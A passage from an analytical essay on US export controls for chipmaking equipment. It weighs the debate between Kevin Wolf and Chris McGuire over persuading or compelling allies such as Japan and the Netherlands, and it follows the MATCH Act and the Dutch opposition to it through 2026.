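Wolf told the commission in 2024 that the new controls were "a victory for BIS and the greater good" because allies had started to find or create legal powers to act outside the traditional regimes. He conceded that the result lacked "a catchy title and a round table". He complained that differences between the lists made compliance complicated and that agencies had too few staff to align them. The EU has since dealt with part of the problem of differing lists without a new regime.

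Wassenaar minus one also depends on governments continuing to attend the arrangement's meetings. Bromley and Maletta write that in March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to these meetings and sharply reduced staff contact with foreign governments. The EU still expanded its list in 2025 and 2026, so the practice can continue for a while with less American involvement. A formal regime would be weakened in the same way if its most powerful member lost interest.

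Wolf's strongest reply is still that the new controls stay within Wassenaar's mandate, but that mandate has proved fairly broad. The EU has added advanced chips and the machines that make them, which are central to US policy on China, to its control list without a new regime. Some governments have gone further on their own. EU law lets member states adopt national lists for reasons of public security or human rights, and in June 2023 Lithuania used this power to ban exports of aircraft engines, machinery and electronic devices that could help foreign states wage war in Ukraine.

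These examples leave a smaller but still substantial gap under Wolf's second argument for a new regime. Wassenaar minus one can cover the advanced etching machine from the previous section but not the older one, because restricting the older machine's sale to an advanced chip factory requires an end-use control. Wolf said that, as of May 2024, only the United States had such a control on unlisted items for advanced chip production in China.

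## Whether allies should be persuaded or compelled

In November 2025 a Japanese company could still sell the older etching machine to an advanced Chinese chip factory, because Japan had no end-use control to prevent it. The United States could try to convince Japan that such a control would serve Japan's own security. It could also use the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to certain foreign-made goods, to require the Japanese company to apply for a US license.

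The United States already has a version of that rule for chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes it in his testimony to Congress, *Protecting the Foundation* (2025). Since December 2024 it has covered foreign tools that contain any US content, or even a chip made with US equipment. It applies if that type of tool is restricted throughout China, or if the tool is going to certain advanced Chinese factories. But it exempts tools from 33 allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. McGuire wants to suspend the exemption. Wolf thinks controls will last only if allies believe in them, and the Dutch government objects to Washington making the decision at all.

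### What Wolf heard abroad

Wolf told the US-China commission in May 2024 that he regularly spoke at export control conferences in allied countries, and that most people there did not see what the new controls had to do with security. They asked how a memory chip was related to a nuclear weapon. He summed up a common attitude as "North Korea is a threat. China is a market." He said most suspected Washington of using the controls as industrial policy to help particular US companies, while some understood the purpose but kept quiet because rules that bound only American companies gave their own companies an advantage.

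Wolf warned that these were sweeping generalizations and that US officials probably had more direct conversations than he did. He met academics, journalists and company representatives as well as officials, so their doubts may not be their governments' positions.

Wolf replied that the motive was national security, although a broader kind than export controls had traditionally served. He said that, as a lawyer for many US companies, he could confirm that the controls were not meant to give them an advantage. He told his audiences that their fighter jets might one day face Chinese jets improved with civilian chips. Most people said they then understood the American motives better, but Wolf conceded that, apart from a few officials in close allied governments, most people he met still saw no need for the controls.

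Dutch policy offers better evidence that persuasion can work. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a CSIS study (Allen and Goldston 2025), describes how the first Trump administration reportedly used classified intelligence in 2019 to persuade Dutch leaders to restrict exports of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. These machines print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. In October 2020 the Dutch defense ministry concluded in a memo that continued exports of advanced chip technology would make a NATO member more likely to have to defend itself against advanced weapons. The memo also mentioned an "emphatic appeal" from the United States, so American pressure probably mattered too.

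Wolf would like allied militaries to be more involved in these discussions, which trade and foreign ministries usually handle. The Dutch memo suggests this could help, because a defense ministry is more likely to ask what a chip might do in a weapon.

### What the United States could offer

Wolf accepts that allies are more exposed to Chinese retaliation than the United States is. He offered the commission 16 ideas for making new controls easier to accept, while warning that most were probably bad ideas for other reasons. They included:

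- agreements on critical minerals, including stockpiles of those that China might withhold in retaliation
- lower US tariffs in the industries that the controls affect
- easier access to US government contracts
- more work visas for citizens of participating countries
- a place at the front of the line for G7 membership, which he thought might interest South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands

The minerals agreements respond most directly to the threat of retaliation. Most of the other ideas would benefit people and companies other than those losing sales. McGuire puts ASML's 2024 sales to China at more than $11.5 billion and says every major equipment maker gets about 40 percent of its revenue there. More visas for Dutch engineers would not make up for much of that lost revenue. Several ideas would also require Congress to change laws that protect American industries, such as the rules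 on government purchasing.

Wolf does not rule out pressuring allies. He says the United States cannot get the controls it needs "solely" through leverage and arm-twisting, and his proposed special envoy would advise on disincentives as well as incentives. The US license exception of September 2024, which resembles one of his ideas, already puts some pressure on allies, but it affects only what American companies can send them. Ending the exemption for allied toolmakers would affect what Dutch and Japanese companies can send to China.

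### The cost of waiting

Wolf and McGuire testified at a House hearing on chipmaking tools on November 20, 2025, as did Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation. Ball said the United States had restricted its own toolmakers without getting allies to do the same. He called the result the "worst of both worlds" because American companies lost revenue while China still advanced, according to Medill on the Hill (2025), a Northwestern University news site.

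A few weeks earlier, the House committee on competition with China had published an investigation of the five largest toolmakers. PYMNTS's *US Lawmakers Sound Alarm Over China's Access to Advanced Chip Tools* (2025) reports the committee's finding that inconsistent controls had let Chinese companies legally buy nearly $40 billion of advanced equipment. This appears to be the total for 2024, because the sales figures McGuire gives for that year, using the committee's report, add up to at least $37 billion: more than $20 billion for the three American companies, $11.5 billion for ASML and $5.5 billion for Tokyo Electron of Japan.

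American companies therefore made about half of these sales, so the total is a poor measure of allied governments' failure to match US rules. More relevantly, the committee also found that between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that US companies were restricted from supplying, while their total revenue from China rose by only 50 percent. The two companies seem to have replaced American suppliers at some factories. However, five of the restricted factories were also among the 30 largest customers of every major toolmaker, including the American ones, so the US rules had gaps too.

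Negotiation also gave Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Japan and the Netherlands announced their plans in March 2023, but the Japanese controls took effect only in July and the Dutch ones in September. Allen and Goldston cite a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data, which found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of these imports came from the Netherlands and Japan. According to McGuire, China also bought 90 of ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. These are less advanced than extreme ultraviolet machines, but China needs them to make advanced chips.

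Wolf had also told the commission that differences between US and allied rules were a serious problem. From what he called "anecdotes and impressions", he expected the tool-specific controls that Japan and the Netherlands shared to be quite effective, but he thought US restrictions on end uses, end users and services were quickly becoming ineffective because no other country had adopted them. The US government could not determine how effective the controls were either, because BIS lacked the resources to evaluate most of them properly.

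McGuire offers more evidence that the controls have worked. He says China's most advanced chip production was two generations behind the leading companies in 2019 and three generations behind by November 2025. But he does not separate the effect of allied controls from that of American ones, so his comparison cannot show how much allied agreement contributed.

### Are allies unable or unwilling?

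Wolf often stresses that allied governments lack the legal powers to copy US controls. Allen and Goldston surveyed those powers in March 2025 and concluded that allies generally could restrict advanced chips and chipmaking tools outside the regimes, so missing powers could not fully explain why allies had done less than the United States. The table lists the powers Allen and Goldston found and the obstacles their findings suggest.

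| Type of control | Allied powers in early 2025 | Main obstacle to matching US rules |
|---|---|---|
| List-based | National governments could add chips and tools themselves | Willingness |
| End-user | EU countries had to use sanctions; Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had narrower powers than the United States | Law and willingness |
| End-use | Mostly limited to weapons of mass destruction and military uses | Law |
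| Services | Limited to weapons of mass destruction | How governments interpret the law |

Japan based its 2023 controls on a law first passed in 1949, and the Netherlands relied on the EU provision for national lists. Both governments could have acted earlier with the same powers.

Services are a less clear case. The United States also had a rule that was mainly about weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 BIS decided that helping a Chinese factory make advanced chips could count as support for such weapons, so it began requiring licenses for that work. Allen and Goldston call this a novel judgment. Allied governments do not interpret their own rules this way, and Wolf says none is willing to. An ally could therefore lack the power to control these services partly because it rejects the interpretation that would provide it.

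The obstacle is more clearly legal when a control targets one country. German officials told Allen and Goldston that Germany could target a single country only through sanctions, and EU sanctions require every member state to agree. Another EU government could therefore block a German restriction aimed only at Chinese chip factories, much as Russia can block a Wassenaar proposal.

Allies have continued to add tools to their export control lists. The Netherlands extended its controls to more deep ultraviolet machines in September 2024, and in January 2025 it announced controls on measuring and testing equipment. Germany added equipment for inspecting and etching wafers in July 2024. Japan proposed adding another 21 items in January 2025 and was planning a list of buyers that might divert goods to military use.

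By November 2025, the gaps Wolf had described 18 months earlier were smaller but still there. McGuire says allied restrictions covering all of China now matched the American ones, and that allies also blocked sales of some additional tools to advanced Chinese factories. But they still let their companies sell older tools to those factories, and they mostly did not restrict servicing. He doubts that China could keep its deep ultraviolet machines running without ASML's help.

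Countries with identical control lists can still get different results. The United States generally presumes it will refuse licenses to send controlled chips to China, while Japan reportedly did not apply such a presumption to its 2023 controls. Companies can also avoid controls by moving production. After Japan tightened controls on certain chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea in 2019, some Japanese companies made them at their South Korean subsidiaries instead. Japan had no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule to stop this.

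### How long could pressure work?

McGuire wants the foreign direct product rule to apply to all allies until they fully match US controls, at which point Washington would exempt them. If an ally could not or would not match a particular control, the rule would still apply to the items it covers. He compares this to how the United States built the coalition against Russia in 2022, but those allies were responding to an invasion, and most already wanted to restrict exports to Russia. The United States has used similar pressure on South Korea since December 2024, when it applied the rule to South Korean chipmaking tools and advanced memory chips because South Korea had no equivalent controls.

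McGuire and Wolf disagree about how long such a rule would work. Wolf expects foreign toolmakers to eventually replace the American technology in their tools, which McGuire considers practically impossible. Every tool contains an advanced chip that nobody can make without US technology, so a company would have to remove American technology from the entire chip supply chain. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's advanced machines also need components that only US companies make.

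McGuire argues that the rule already works, noting that sales to restricted Chinese factories slowed in the three months after it took effect. These were sales by American toolmakers, some of which had been supplying the factories through foreign subsidiaries, so they show that US companies respond to the rule but not how exempt Dutch and Japanese companies would. He also says that only China is trying to remove US technology from its supply chain. But allies may have had little reason to try while they were exempt, and ending the exemption would give them one.

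McGuire's argument is stronger if the controls need to last only about a decade. He cites an estimate by ASML's chief executive that China is 10 to 15 years from making machines as advanced as ASML's. If allied companies took that long to replace American technology, Wolf could be right that they would do it, but it could happen too late to matter much for these controls.

McGuire's proposed controls might be harder for allies to accept than the existing ones. He would restrict all tools that can process 300-millimeter wafers, the size used for advanced chips. Factories also use these tools to make many older chips, and he presents slowing China's production of those chips as a benefit. As with the cheap car chips in the earlier example, it is difficult to separate security from protection for chipmakers outside China. The controls would also make Wolf's assurances about American motives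 less convincing.

### When Wolf would act alone

Wolf expects most US-only controls to fail eventually, so he considers seeking allied agreement part of making a control effective. In his 2024 testimony, he rejected the charge that people who call for allied controls are just making excuses not to act.

Wolf accepts unilateral controls in several cases. In his view, the United States should restrict instruments of torture and mass surveillance without waiting for a human rights regime, because it has a moral duty to act even if the control is less effective. It can also act alone to prevent harm to its soldiers, or where it has a unique advantage in a technology and national security requires a control. The US export control law of 2018 also allows unilateral controls on emerging technologies, but they should become multilateral within three years unless there is a good reason not to. Wolf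 concludes that officials who act first should expect the relevant allies to follow soon.

Whether chipmaking tools fall under the exception for a unique American advantage depends largely on who is right about redesign. American companies do not make every important tool, but if McGuire is right, no foreign company can make an advanced one without American companies. Wolf set out these exceptions about two years before Congress took up the MATCH Act, and they are not a position on that bill.

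### From negotiation to the MATCH Act

In March 2025 BIS, under its new head Jeffrey Kessler, turned away from formal talks with allies. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes limits on travel and foreign contacts, as well as "massive staff departures", including experts who had negotiated earlier agreements. It warns that BIS might struggle to resume formal talks even if it wanted to.

Compelling allies would also take staff, since BIS would have to write the rules, process foreign companies' license applications and investigate violations abroad. At the November 2025 hearing, Wolf urged Congress to find ways to give BIS more technical experts, Mandarin speakers and people with intelligence experience. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, argued that other countries might see new controls as a return to the trade war because President Trump had turned export controls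 into a bargaining tool.

Congress then took up the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The bill would give allies 150 days to match US controls on chipmaking equipment. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies through the foreign direct product rule.

An ally could add a machine to its national list within the 150-day deadline. A new end-use or services control might require legislation, which would probably take longer. The EU took far longer than 150 days to work around the Russian veto. For controls of this kind, the deadline would mainly delay the American rule.

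The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a group of export control bills on April 22, 2026, while the Trump administration was holding back from major new restrictions, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026). In June, Representative Baumgartner's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed adding the MATCH Act's text to the annual defense bill. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported that by July there was a move to include three measures on exports to China in the bill, apparently the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act.

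Chinese companies had been using advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centers without importing them, and the administration acted alone to restrict this. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Washington depends less on allied consent for these controls than for controls on chipmaking tools, because American companies design the chips.

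The Dutch government has led the opposition to the MATCH Act. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in mid-November the government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on November 26 that the bill went "too far", partly because it covered technologies that cannot be used to make AI chips. *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, also reports that he objected to foreign measures that undermine Dutch sovereignty on national security. Congress could meet the objection about scope by covering fewer tools, but the objection about sovereignty would remain because the United States would still be deciding what a Dutch company may sell.

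Sjoerdsma also said the bill would put European industry at a disadvantage (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). But the Netherlands has repeatedly restricted ASML's exports itself, so it does not object to every control that reduces the company's sales.

On December 2, beside President Emmanuel Macron in Paris, Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the MATCH Act's proposed chip restrictions "extremely unwise" (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'*, 2026). The next day Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip measures to the defense bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach three export control bills, and that Congress could release the text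 within days. The House and Senate had considered different versions of the defense bill, so the MATCH Act's final terms were still uncertain.

Jetten then announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). Sjoerdsma had already told parliament that if the bill passed, the Netherlands would try to stop it from taking effect. ASML might still comply because it depends on American components, but the United States would then be enforcing its rule against the wishes of the government best placed to inspect ASML's exports.
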